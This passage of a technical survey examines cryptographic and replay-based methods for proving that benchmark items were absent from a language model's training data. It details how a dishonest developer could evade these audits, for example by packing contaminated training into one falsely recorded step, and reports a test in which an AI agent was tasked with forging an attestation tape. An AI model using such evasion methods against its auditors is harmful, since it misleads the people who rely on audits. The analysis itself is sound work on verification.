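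The proof takes so little computation partly because it covers much less. It takes the vectors as given, so the developer would still have to prove that each one came from a committed document. It also guarantees only that the developer searched the committed index correctly. Avramov and colleagues leave proof that the index is well formed to other techniques. A dishonest developer could store the vector of a leaked question without linking any other vector to it, so that no search would reach it and every proof would still be valid.

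Even an honest index misses some matches. Avramov and colleagues measure recall, the share of queries for which the search returns the true nearest neighbour, and report practical settings with a recall above 0.9 on every dataset. That is good enough for a search engine, but in an exclusion proof a miss can become a false statement of absence. If the corpus held near-copies of 1,000 benchmark items, a recall of 0.9 would leave about 100 of them undetected. (Near-copies may be easier to find than the average nearest neighbour, in which case fewer would escape.)

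The auditor could measure recall by picking random documents from the corpus, rewording them and searching for the results. This would expose a poor index, but probably not one that hides only 1,000 documents out of ten billion. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that it built the index correctly from every leaf. Producing this proof takes more computation for a larger corpus, but the developer would need to do it only once.

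In a 2026 position paper, Untila proposes a system for "Zero-Knowledge Semantic Non-Membership", which would prove that no document in a corpus exceeds a stated threshold of similarity to a queried document. Untila acknowledges that similarity search inside a zero-knowledge proof requires a lot of computation, and suggests reducing it with similarity-preserving hashes and a hierarchy of checks. The paper has no experiments, so the design's computing requirements and error rate are unknown. Untila writes that no existing system combines semantic fingerprints with zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose. ZKAudit's copyright audit comes close to being a counterexample, though only for 1,020 images.

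### Setting the threshold

If the distance threshold $t$ is too small, paraphrases go undetected, and if it is too large, unrelated texts count as matches and an honest developer cannot produce the proof. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold worked even within MMLU. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 identified reworded questions in abstract algebra but missed many in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false matches in abstract algebra.

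Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar problem with real data. Among the MBPP and CodeForces pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates, so a rule based on that threshold would still flag many non-duplicates. For MuSR, the closest matches in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a duplicate. The parties would therefore need to test thresholds on each benchmark, using known paraphrases and known non-matches, before the developer commits to one.

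Both groups used embeddings only to find candidates, then had a language model decide which were matches. On Yang and colleagues' MMLU test pairs, this method had an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of at least 0.94 out of 1. Spiesberger and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, but missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a subset of the other.

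Proving a large model's judgement of each candidate in zero knowledge would add a lot of computation. It would be simpler for the developer to show the closest matches to the auditor, who decides which ones count. With 100 matches for each of 1,000 items, the auditor would see at most 100,000 documents, or 0.001% of a corpus of ten billion.

Any large collection of code contains other versions of the simple tasks in a benchmark like MBPP, so changing the similarity threshold won't help prove that near-copies are absent. An honest developer can still prove that exact copies are absent, but has to admit that near-copies are present.

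### Practice on the same skill

The line between a near-copy and a different text is not obvious. Yang and colleagues found a GSM8K training problem that asks about three people's ages in the same way as a test problem, but with different names and numbers. They left open whether such a pair counts as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a training problem is a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the training problem is more general. By that standard, a textbook exercise on nested lists could contaminate an MBPP problem about flattening a nested list.

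Their experiments give some support to a broad definition. After they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, its accuracy on that half rose from 66% to about 86%. Accuracy rose by the same amount on the other half, although the model had seen no duplicates of those questions. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings made almost no difference, so a shared topic was not enough to raise accuracy. Scores on a related benchmark of detective stories did not improve, but this is weak evidence that the model learned only a narrow skill, because its scores there were close to chance throughout.

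Results differed on other benchmarks. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised the score, and some combinations of changes lowered it. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

The MuSR result limits what even a perfect similarity proof can show. A developer could prove that the corpus contains no near-copy of any question in the second half, and the model would still score 20 points higher on those questions because it had trained on the first half. An exclusion claim should therefore cover only texts that reveal a particular question or its answer, since a proof about individual items cannot rule out training on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second benchmark from the same field alongside the main one, to show whether a gain extends beyond one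 style of question. They also acknowledge that some developers intentionally try to include every common task in training.

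## Keeping the benchmark and the corpus secret from each other

An absence proof for a private benchmark risks disclosing both the benchmark and the training corpus. If the evaluator shows the developer the test questions, the developer can train the next model on them, which would spoil the benchmark. If the developer shows the evaluator the corpus, or even a list of its contents, competitors may learn which sources the developer chose and in what proportions. Several cryptographic methods keep either the benchmark or the corpus secret, and a few protect both.

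### Asking by hash

In the simplest method, the evaluator sends the hash of each item instead of its text. The developer looks up the hash in the tree and returns an absence proof. This is reasonably safe for a long, original question, because nobody could guess it word for word.

Short or formulaic items are easy to recover from their hashes. If a benchmark asks for the product of two four-digit numbers, always in the same words, there are 81 million possible questions. A good graphics card computes about 20 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it can try them all in about 4 milliseconds.

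Queries by n-gram are even less safe. An item of 200 tokens has 188 overlapping 13-grams, each sharing 12 tokens with the next. A developer who knows one of them can find its neighbour by trying every token in the vocabulary as the missing one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the whole item takes at most 19 million hashes, or about a millisecond. The developer can often get the first 13-gram without searching, because a common phrase in the item will match a leaf of the corpus.

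Hashing each item together with a random string would stop the guessing. But the developer's leaves do not contain that string, so a leaked item would no longer match its copy in the corpus.

### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

An *oblivious pseudorandom function* replaces the public hash with one that needs a secret key. The developer holds the key $k$. The evaluator can get the keyed hash of an item with the developer's help, but the developer does not learn the item and the evaluator does not learn the key. A common version works in a group like those used for pairing-based accumulators:

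1. The evaluator hashes the item to a group element $P$, picks a random number $r$ and sends $P^r$.
2. The developer raises this to the power $k$ and returns $P^{rk}$.
3. The evaluator undoes $r$ and is left with $P^k$, the keyed hash.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23 with $P = 3$, whose powers repeat every 11 steps. With $r = 4$, the evaluator sends $3^4 = 12$. The developer's key is 5, so the reply is $12^5 = 18$. The evaluator raises this to the power 3, which undoes $r$ because $3 \times 4 = 12$ is one more than 11. The result is $18^3 = 13$, which equals $3^5$. The developer saw only 12, which could have come from any item.

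The developer builds the tree from the keyed hashes of its documents. The evaluator must not send a keyed hash back to ask for an absence proof, because the developer knows $k$ and could test guesses at the benchmark item against it. The developer can instead hand over all the leaves, which take up 320 GB for ten billion documents, and the evaluator can search them privately. Anyone with the leaves can rebuild the tree and confirm its order, which rules out the unsorting attack. Unlike plain hashes, keyed hashes can't be computed without the developer's help, so the developer can limit the number of guesses at its documents to the number of benchmark items.

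A dishonest developer could answer queries with a different key, so that nothing would match. Verifiable versions of the function prevent this. In these, the developer publishes $g^k$ once and attaches to each reply a short proof that it used the same $k$. The auditor also has to check that the leaves were computed with this key, for example by picking training documents at random and asking for their inclusion proofs.

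This method does not suit a tree of n-grams, whose leaves take up hundreds of terabytes. Private information retrieval would let the evaluator fetch a single leaf without revealing which one, but in standard schemes the developer's server must process the entire tree for every query.

### What the answers give away

An absence proof from a sorted tree of plain hashes reveals two neighbouring leaves, so for a benchmark of 1,000 items, the evaluator sees up to 2,000 document hashes. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web, so an evaluator with a copy of Common Crawl could hash every page and look for matches. This works only if the evaluator can reproduce the developer's text extraction.

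The exposed documents are effectively a random sample, because hashes are unrelated to content. A sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate the corpus's composition. If a fifth of the documents came from one source, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the true share. The share of hashes that match no public page would give some indication of how much licensed or private text the developer uses.

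A single proof also reveals the size of the corpus. If the leaf in position five billion has a hash halfway through the possible range, the corpus has about ten billion documents, with a typical error of 0.001%.

An evaluator can learn more by asking about texts that are not benchmark items. Each random string can expose a new pair of neighbouring leaves, so a million queries would reveal up to two million leaves. A newspaper posing as an evaluator could submit its own articles and see which ones the developer fails to prove absent. No cryptography can prevent this second type of probing, because the newspaper wants the answer to the query. The developer needs a limit on the number of queries and some assurance that they come from a real benchmark.

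A sparse tree leaks less if the developer stores a random value in each filled leaf, because the evaluator then can't guess a document and recompute the hashes in a proof from it. But the proof still reveals the size of the empty region around the item, and therefore roughly how many documents the tree holds.

### Zero-knowledge sets

A zero-knowledge set reveals only whether the queried item is present, and hides even the size of the set. Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced it in 2003. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma's 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes and implements their construction.

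It uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number $m$, the developer picks a random $r$ and computes

$$c = g^m \cdot h^r,$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and nobody knows an $e$ with $h = g^e$. The random $r$ hides $m$ completely. If the developer did know $e$, the commitment would no longer be binding, because $c$ would equal $g^{m + er}$ and many pairs of $m$ and $r$ give the same sum. Suppose that exponents repeat every 11 steps and that $e = 3$, $m = 5$ and $r = 1$. The sum is 8. The developer could later claim that $m = 0$ and $r = 10$, because $3 \times 10 = 30$ also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11.

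Micali, Rabin and Kilian use this weakness on purpose, in the empty parts of the tree:

1. The hash of each document determines its leaf, as in a sparse tree. Sharma's tree has 128 levels.
2. Every node has its own version of $h$. On the paths that lead to real documents, the developer uses a power of $h$, so these commitments are binding.
3. At the top of each empty subtree, the developer places one node with a power of $g$ instead. The developer knows the exponent and can open this node to any value. The tree stores nothing below it.
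4. Each inner node commits to a hash of its two children, and the developer publishes the root.
5. To prove that a document is present, the developer opens every node on its path and shows that each one uses a power of $h$.
6. To prove that an item is absent, the developer opens the real nodes down to the empty subtree, then makes up new nodes from there to the item's leaf, which holds 0 for "absent". The developer opens the top node of the empty subtree to whatever value fits the new nodes.

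Every absence proof covers all 128 levels, and the verifier cannot tell real nodes from invented ones, so the proof does not show where the nearest documents are. A developer cannot forge an absence proof for a document that has a real path, because the nodes on that path are binding. As with the other structures, later checks on the training run must still require inclusion proofs.

Sharma measured about 20 KB per proof, so the proofs for a 1,000-item benchmark would total 20 MB. Building the tree takes much more work. A tree for ten billion documents needs about two trillion nodes. At 100 microseconds per node, building it would take six years of processor time, or a little over two days on a thousand cores. The construction needs no secret setup, but a quantum computer could find $e$ and forge proofs.

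A zero-knowledge set protects the corpus but not the benchmark. To prove that an item's leaf is empty, the developer has to know which leaf it is, and can then test guesses about the item against the leaf's address, just as it could against a plain hash.

### Private set intersection with committed inputs

Private set intersection lets two parties compare their sets so that one or both learn which elements the sets share, but nothing else about the other party's set. The developer would enter the corpus and the evaluator would enter the benchmark. An empty result would mean that no benchmark item matched.

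In ordinary private set intersection, nobody checks what the parties put in, so a dishonest developer could leave out the leaked documents, and a dishonest evaluator could add texts to see which ones match. If the possible elements can be listed, the evaluator could add all of them and learn the developer's whole set. In *Authenticated Private Set Intersection*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with Merkle trees. Both parties announce the roots of their sets in advance. Before computing the intersection, they exchange a path for every element and stop if any path fails to lead to the announced root.

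The version designed to resist malicious parties took 2.2 seconds and about 10 MB of communication for two sets of 65,536 elements. If time and communication grew in proportion to set size, a corpus of ten billion documents would take about four days and 1.6 TB.

The protocol has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, the paths contain the hash of each element, so either side can test guesses about the other's data. Second, the parties must show valid paths for the sets they announced, but the protocol doesn't force them to use those sets when computing the intersection. A developer could send valid paths for the full corpus, then leave the leaked documents out of the computation. Preventing this would require a further proof that each party used the set it announced.

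Sharma also points out that private set intersection produces nothing that a third party can check later. It would suit a developer and an evaluator who want to settle the matter between themselves, but a developer who wants to convince the public would need an auditor to take part or watch.

### Committing to the benchmark instead

The evaluator can instead commit to the benchmark and prove that each training document is absent from it. The committed set is then very small, and the developer never needs to see a query. But this requires one proof per training document.

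Sharma's thesis uses this arrangement for a different dispute. A bank suspects that a financial technology company trained a model on stolen customer records, and wants to show this to an auditor without disclosing the records. The protocol has four steps:

1. The bank commits to its records as a zero-knowledge set and publishes the root.
2. Before training starts, the company publishes a commitment to each of its training samples.
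3. After training, the company provides a proof of training, which shows that it computed the model correctly from committed data.
4. The bank proves to the auditor, for each of the company's commitments, whether the sample is in the bank's set.

For a benchmark, the evaluator would take the bank's place. The auditor would also need inclusion proofs for the questions used in scoring. Without them, an evaluator working with the developer could commit to an empty set, and any item could then be proven absent from it.

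This arrangement has an important advantage over having the developer commit to the corpus as a searchable tree, where the auditor needs evidence that the tree contains every training document. Here, the evaluator goes through the committed training samples one by one, so there is no separate tree from which a leaked sample could be missing.

Sharma tested the set check with 4,096 bank records and 4,096 training samples, of which between 5% and 100% came from the bank. The auditor identified every sample correctly. Nobody tried to forge a proof in these tests, so they confirm only that honest proofs pass. The protection against cheating depends on the mathematical argument. The models were linear and logistic regressions, which are far simpler than language models.

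The thesis reports that the set check takes 4.5 milliseconds for a sample in the set and produces a 20 KB proof, whatever the size of the set. Nearly all training documents would be absent from a benchmark, and for an absent sample Sharma reports 6.5 milliseconds in one experiment and 11.5 in another. At those speeds, checking ten billion documents would take a single process between 750 and 1,330 days and produce 200 TB of proofs. A thousand processor cores could finish in about a day, so the size of the proofs may be the larger obstacle. A sparse tree over the corpus needs less than 1 MB of proofs for a benchmark of 1,000 items.

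These figures are for whole documents, so the check would miss a question quoted inside a longer page. Checking all the n-grams in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 300,000 TB and more than 3,000 years of processor time.

The protocol also protects the corpus poorly. The bank and the company must compute the same commitment for the same record, so the commitments contain no randomness. Anyone could compute the commitment for a public web page and look for it in the published list. Sharma suggests adding random values to hide the data, but then identical records would no longer match.

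The most serious gap, as Sharma acknowledges, is that the protocol assumes but does not prove that the company's two commitments encode the same data. The company commits to its data column by column for the proof of training and sample by sample for the set check. A dishonest company could train on the benchmark, commit to the real data for the proof of training, and commit to a clean dataset for the set check, and both checks would pass. Sharma describes a proof linking the two commitments as the highest priority for future work.

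### Who publishes what, and when

Each side could cheat by waiting to see what the other does. A developer who knew the queries could remove matching documents before committing to the corpus. An evaluator without a fixed list of items could keep adding texts to probe the corpus. The following order of steps prevents both.

| Step | Who | What they publish | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | the canonical form and matching rule | neither side knows yet which texts would match |
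| 2 | evaluator | the benchmark root, with each item hashed together with a random string | the evaluator can no longer add texts, and the developer cannot guess the items |
| 3 | developer | the corpus root, before the first training step | the developer can no longer remove documents |
| 4 | developer | a root for each later phase of training, then a hash of the final weights | the model is fixed before anyone scores it |
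| 5 | evaluator | the queries, which the auditor checks against the benchmark root | the queries cannot influence the corpus or the model |
| 6 | developer | the absence proofs | the auditor can check them against roots that are already public |

The evaluator should run the benchmark only after step 4, because scoring a model on the developer's own servers reveals the questions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, recommend a similar order for model audits in general, in which the provider commits first and the auditor draws the test data afterwards, so that the test data is independent of the model and its training data.

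### Exclusion by date

If the evaluator writes the benchmark after the developer has committed to the corpus, the dates alone can establish exclusion. Suppose the developer posts the corpus root in March, in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the evaluator writes new questions in June. The corpus cannot contain questions that did not exist in March, so the developer does not need an absence proof and neither side has to reveal anything.

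Dates showing that the corpus predates the benchmark also rule out paraphrases and translations of benchmark items, which hash-based proofs miss. Any remaining matches are coincidences, such as two people independently writing the same simple programming task.

The evaluator has to show that the questions are new. A timestamp on the benchmark root proves only that the questions existed by that date, and they could be much older. For questions built from templates, the evaluator can derive the numbers from a public random value released after the corpus root. For other questions, the auditor has to rely on the evaluator's records.

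Exclusion by date fails when the evaluator takes items from older sources. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, came from public code repositories that already contained the solutions. A corpus root from before the benchmark's release would not show whether the corpus included those solutions. A new question adapted from an old textbook exercise has the same problem.

The other common reason this fails is later training. If the developer commits to the pretraining corpus in March but continues training until August, questions written in June could enter the later data. The developer then needs either a root older than the benchmark for every phase of training or an ordinary absence proof for the newer data. Each benchmark also loses this protection over time, because models trained after its first use may have been trained on it.

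A timestamped hash of the final weights gives stronger evidence. If the weights existed before the questions were written, the questions could not have been in any training data, including data the developer never declared. The auditor then needs only evidence that the scored model has those weights, not a corpus root or a proof of training. This is the simplest way to support an exclusion claim, but it works only for benchmarks written after the model was finished.

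### Trusting hardware or people

Secure hardware can compare the corpus and the benchmark without showing either side the other's data. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and sign a record of which program ran. The developer and evaluator would agree on a search program, check the signature, and send their data encrypted. The program would hash the corpus to confirm that it matches the published root, search the corpus for the benchmark items, and release only the result.

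The program runs at close to normal speed, so it could use embeddings or a language model to look for paraphrases, which would take far too much computation in a zero-knowledge proof. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. This is a particular concern when the developer owns the machine. WireTap, a 2025 attack, extracted a signing key from an Intel processor using inexpensive equipment attached to its memory. A developer with such a key could sign a false result.

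The parties could also give a trusted person access to both the benchmark and the corpus. Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded outside assessors in late 2026, though for broader purposes than checking benchmarks.

An assessor with access to the training data could search it for benchmark items, judge near-copies, and ask staff about datasets left out of the commitment, which no absence proof covers. However, readers would have to trust the assessor's judgement, and the developer could restrict what the assessor saw or published. The assessor would also have to keep the benchmark secret while working inside the company, whose systems might record every search. The assessor could avoid this by running the search on their own computer, on leaves that match the published root.

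## Checking by replay that the model was trained on the committed corpus

An absence proof covers only the data under the published root, so it cannot rule out that the developer also trained on undeclared data, meaning data left out of the commitment. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that training on the committed corpus alone produced the scored model's weights.

A replay check can supply some of this evidence. Training adjusts a model's weights over many steps, each time to predict a batch of text slightly better. The same starting weights, batch and settings give almost exactly the same adjustment, so an auditor can repeat a step with the declared batch and compare the result with the recorded one. If the developer slipped a benchmark item into the batch, the two results will differ.

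### Proof-of-Training-Data

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers keep records for such checks, so that governments could enforce rules on large training runs. The record, called a training transcript, contains the data in the order it was used, the training settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Shavit built on the proof-of-learning method of Jia and colleagues but assumed a stronger opponent. Proof-of-learning has to stop someone who holds a finished model from faking its history for less than the cost of training it. A developer hiding a rule violation knows the true history and might pay for a second training run to disguise it.

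*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *Proof-of-Training-Data* as a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. If the developer trained on the dataset $D^*$, the auditor must accept a report of $D^*$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_1$ and reject a report of any other dataset with probability at least $1 - \delta_2$. The rejection bound must hold for any forgery the developer can feasibly compute. Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be far below one half.

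"Any other dataset" includes one that differs by a single document, so a protocol that met this definition would establish whether any undeclared data was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not meet it, and they offer a set of partial checks on the transcript instead. Repeating the whole training run would take too much compute for routine audits, and any check that used much less would almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents.

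One of these fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Without it, a developer could start from weights already trained on the benchmark, or arrange the documents to steer training towards weights chosen in advance. The developer has to derive both from a random seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big).$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the documents, and $r$ is a 32-bit number the developer may choose, which allows several experiments on the same data. If the developer later deletes a leaked document from the declared dataset, the seed changes. This changes the starting weights and the order of all the other documents, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the transcript. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed with a Merkle tree, and the corpus root could then replace the separate document hashes. For training in several phases, the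 developer derives a new seed from each phase's dataset.

The seed cannot stop a developer from mixing in batches from a second, undeclared dataset. For that, the auditor has to examine the checkpoints. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average error of } W \text{ on held-out text} - \text{error of } W \text{ on } d,$$

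where $W$ is a checkpoint. On average, it peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$, then declines. If the peak is missing, the checkpoint probably did not come from the declared data. Testing 1% of the documents is enough, and takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training run.

Retraining is a stronger check but takes more computation. The auditor starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the declared data up to the next checkpoint, and gets weights $\hat{W}_i$. Small hardware errors keep these from matching the reported $W_i$ exactly, so the auditor tests whether

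$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)} < \varepsilon.$$

The fraction compares the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved between the two checkpoints.

### Experiments with GPT-2

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on web text for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. To simulate undeclared data, they enlarged one segment by either 50% with more web text or 5% with computer code.

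The memorisation test missed both additions because it works only on documents the auditor knows about, and the model had trained on all of those. Retraining the affected segment exposed both additions. The weights also moved unusually far during that segment, so an auditor would know where to look.

The same tools detected when a developer joined the start of one training run to the end of another, which could hide the second run's early data. The weights jump at the join, and the model after it shows no memorisation of the data declared before it. Invented checkpoints that smoothed over the jump failed the memorisation test.

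These additions were much larger than a benchmark. Five per cent of a segment is about 25 million tokens, while a benchmark of 1,000 items with 200 tokens each has 200,000. The smaller attack therefore added as much text as more than 120 copies of the benchmark. A single copy would make up only 0.04% of a segment, and the method misses additions that small. A developer can also hide the jump in the weights by leaving out as much declared text as it adds.

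The auditor needs access to the data and weights, as well as hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit proposes that the developer publish only hashes of the transcript, and that the checks then run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Because of the seed, the protocol does not apply to data that is unknown before training starts, as in reinforcement learning.

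### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses*, the 2026 system by Liu and Sharma, runs the replays on the developer's own machines during training. An attesting program works alongside the training code and keeps a chain of signed records, called a tape. The auditor checks the tape and the final weights, and does not have to repeat any training. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program records hashes of the batch, the current weights and the optimizer state, which is a set of running totals that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next.
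2. After the step, it records hashes of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a pseudorandom number from these hashes and the previous record. If the number is below a threshold, such as 0.01, it replays the step.
4. In a replay, it repeats the step from the saved inputs and compares the hash of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it never uses again.

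The developer has to commit to the result of a step before learning whether the program will replay it. The hashes and single-use keys stop the developer from rewriting earlier records.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller *sketch* of them, made by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with fewer columns. For example, suppose a row has three weights and the sketch is their sum. Changing one weight changes the sum, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 leaves it the same. In general, if the sketch keeps $l$ numbers per row, any change it misses must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in that row. The random check of a single weight is more likely to find a change spread over many weights.

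The weights after one step must match the weights before the next, so a developer cannot easily fit extra training between steps. To hide undeclared training, the developer has to disguise it as a declared step by declaring a clean batch, training on a different one, and hoping that the program does not replay that step.

### Looking up benchmark items on the tape

The program hashes each batch twice. An ordinary secure hash fixes the whole batch. A rolling hash, of the kind that the Rabin–Karp algorithm uses, covers every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, with $L = 32$ in Liu and Sharma's sample code. For tokens $t_1$ to $t_L$, numbered by their place in the vocabulary, it is

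$$F = t_1 a^{L-1} + t_2 a^{L-2} + \cdots + t_L \bmod p.$$

With $a = 10$, $p = 97$ and $L = 3$, the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1 give 314 and then 141, which leave remainders of 23 and 44 when divided by 97.

The auditor hashes each 32-token run of a benchmark item and searches the tape for that hash. The same tokens always give the same hash, so if a hash is missing, that run was not in any declared batch. The auditor can search a private copy of the tape without showing the items to the developer. Like a tree of n-grams, the search can miss paraphrases. It can also miss a copy with different capitalization, because it uses the model's own tokens without first converting the text to a canonical form.

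Liu and Sharma call the tape privacy-preserving, but the rolling hashes, as they define them, give the corpus away. Two neighbouring hashes $F$ and $F'$ satisfy

$$F' - aF = t_{L+1} - a^L t_1 \bmod p.$$

In the toy example, both sides leave a remainder of 8. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 64-bit $p$, almost always only one pair of tokens fits, so anyone with $a$, $p$ and the hashes in order can recover the text. A developer with a private corpus could show such a tape only to an auditor allowed to read the corpus.

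The checks an auditor can make also depend on how much the developer discloses. With open data and open weights, the auditor can confirm that the run used all the declared data and nothing else. With open weights alone, the auditor can still check for test items and other additions, but not for declared data that the developer left out of the run. An exclusion claim needs only the check for additions, so the data can stay closed. If the weights are also closed, neither check works, because the auditor cannot match the scored model to the tape.

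### What the attesting program must withstand

The attesting program runs on a computer that the developer controls. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma hide its code and signing keys inside an obfuscated virtual machine, and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. They say they do not consider it exhaustively secure. As a small test, they gave the compiled package to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to forge a tape for a model trained on undeclared data, which it had not managed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the program would withstand a well-funded developer with months to attack it. Their security proofs assume a stronger version, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the attesting program ran correctly.

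Undeclared data can also enter through the starting weights or the training program. A developer could start from a model that was already trained on the benchmark, and Liu and Sharma give no guarantee against this beyond letting the auditor inspect the starting weights. Choi and colleagues' seed would rule this out for a model trained from scratch. The training program could contain the benchmark as a built-in constant, so the auditor has to limit the program's size. At 17 bits per token, 200,000 tokens take up only 425 KB, and compression would reduce that further.

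| Where undeclared data enters | Check by Choi and colleagues | Check by Liu and Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | the seed determines them | the auditor inspects them, with no guarantee |
| Training program | the auditor reads the code | a limit on the size of the compiled program |
| Extra training between recorded steps | retraining, if the auditor picks that segment | the weight sketches stop matching |
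| A false batch in a recorded step | retraining, if the auditor picks that segment | replay, if the program picks that step |

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, with 1% of steps replayed. A short run of a 100-million-parameter model gave bit-for-bit identical results with and without the system. When training is this repeatable, even one extra benchmark item visibly changes the result of a replayed step. A run on thousands of GPUs may be harder to repeat so exactly.

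### How many false steps sampling catches

If the program replays a share $p$ of all steps and the developer falsifies $k$ of them, each false step escapes with probability $1 - p$. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

| False steps | 1% of steps replayed | 10% replayed | 50% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
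| 460 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of steps and almost always detected swapped, added and removed text. But the changes they tested were large enough to poison a model and spread evenly over the run. For benchmark items, detection depends more on how they are spread across steps than on how many there are. If a developer puts one item into each of 1,000 steps, the chance of detection is 99.996%. But all 1,000 items would fit in less than half of one GPT-2 batch, and a developer who puts them there falsifies only one step and has a 1% chance of being caught.

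The paper's soundness theorem agrees with this calculation, but only for false steps that alter the optimizer state. Under the theorem, a tape with $k$ false steps passes with probability at most $\bar{\varepsilon}^k$, where $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the highest probability that any one false step escapes detection. A false step that alters the optimizer state escapes with probability at most $1 - p$, which gives the formula above. Training on a different batch with a standard optimizer normally alters that state.

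The bound is much weaker if the developer keeps the optimizer state honest and changes only the weights, in a way that the sketch misses. The program then relies on its check of one random weight. If the change affects $G$ of the model's $N$ weights, a false step escapes with probability

$$1 - p\,\frac{G}{N}.$$

If a verifier replays 1% of the training steps and a hidden change affects 1% of the weights, the chance of detecting the change is one in 10,000. But such changes may be hard to make. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's outputs without changing its sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

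A developer might also repeat a dishonest run until every false step escapes detection. Liu and Sharma prevent this by registering each attempt and counting an abandoned one as a failure. They add that even without this rule, a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs on average, but that is true only with about 460 false steps. With one false step, the first attempt escapes detection 99% of the time.

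### What one exposure is worth

A 1% chance of detection would matter less if a single pass over the benchmark barely changed the score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. In preliminary runs, one exposure often raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. From their results for four exposures, they estimate that one exposure raises accuracy by up to three points in models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter.

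Larger models may need less exposure. *Hubble* (2025) reports that its models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, gained on three benchmarks after one exposure when trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect was weaker when they were trained on 500 billion. One exposure probably raises scores less when the model has to write out a full solution, since Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no gain from up to ten copies.

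Training on the benchmark several times is far more valuable than training on it once, and does not require many more false steps. For each number of exposures, the next table gives Bordt and colleagues' results for their 1.6-billion-parameter model and the number of GPT-2 batches needed to hold that many copies of a 200,000-token benchmark.

| Copies of each question | Gain in accuracy | Full batches needed | Chance of detection, 1% replayed |
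|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 points | 2 | 2% |
| 12 | 30 points | 5 | 5% |
| 144 | 43 points | 59 | 45% |

Bordt and colleagues scattered the copies throughout the run, so packing them together could change the gains. With batches ten times larger, 144 copies would fit in six steps, and the chance of detection would fall to 6%.

Even this makes cheating look harder than it is. The tape contains the model's state before and after each step, but a dishonest developer can do more than one step's worth of training in between. The developer could pause the run, train on the benchmark a hundred times, and record the outcome as the result of one clean batch. Every later step would be computed correctly from the contaminated weights. Under the theorem, this is one false step, so the guaranteed chance of detection is at most 1%. An auditor who also had checkpoints from shortly before and after might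 notice the jump in the weights, as in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

### Replaying more of the final steps

Later training on other text weakens the effect of contamination, so a cheater gains most from a false step near the end of a run. Bordt and colleagues took partly trained checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model, and exposed them to benchmark questions four times. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after another 25,000 steps of ordinary training. In the Hubble experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, text inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory in the final model, while text inserted only in the last quarter left more memory than the same text spread throughout training.

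Fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training after pretraining, is a particular risk for the same reason. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models on hidden facts that determined the answers to invented programming tasks, repeating each record 32 times. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and the gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks.

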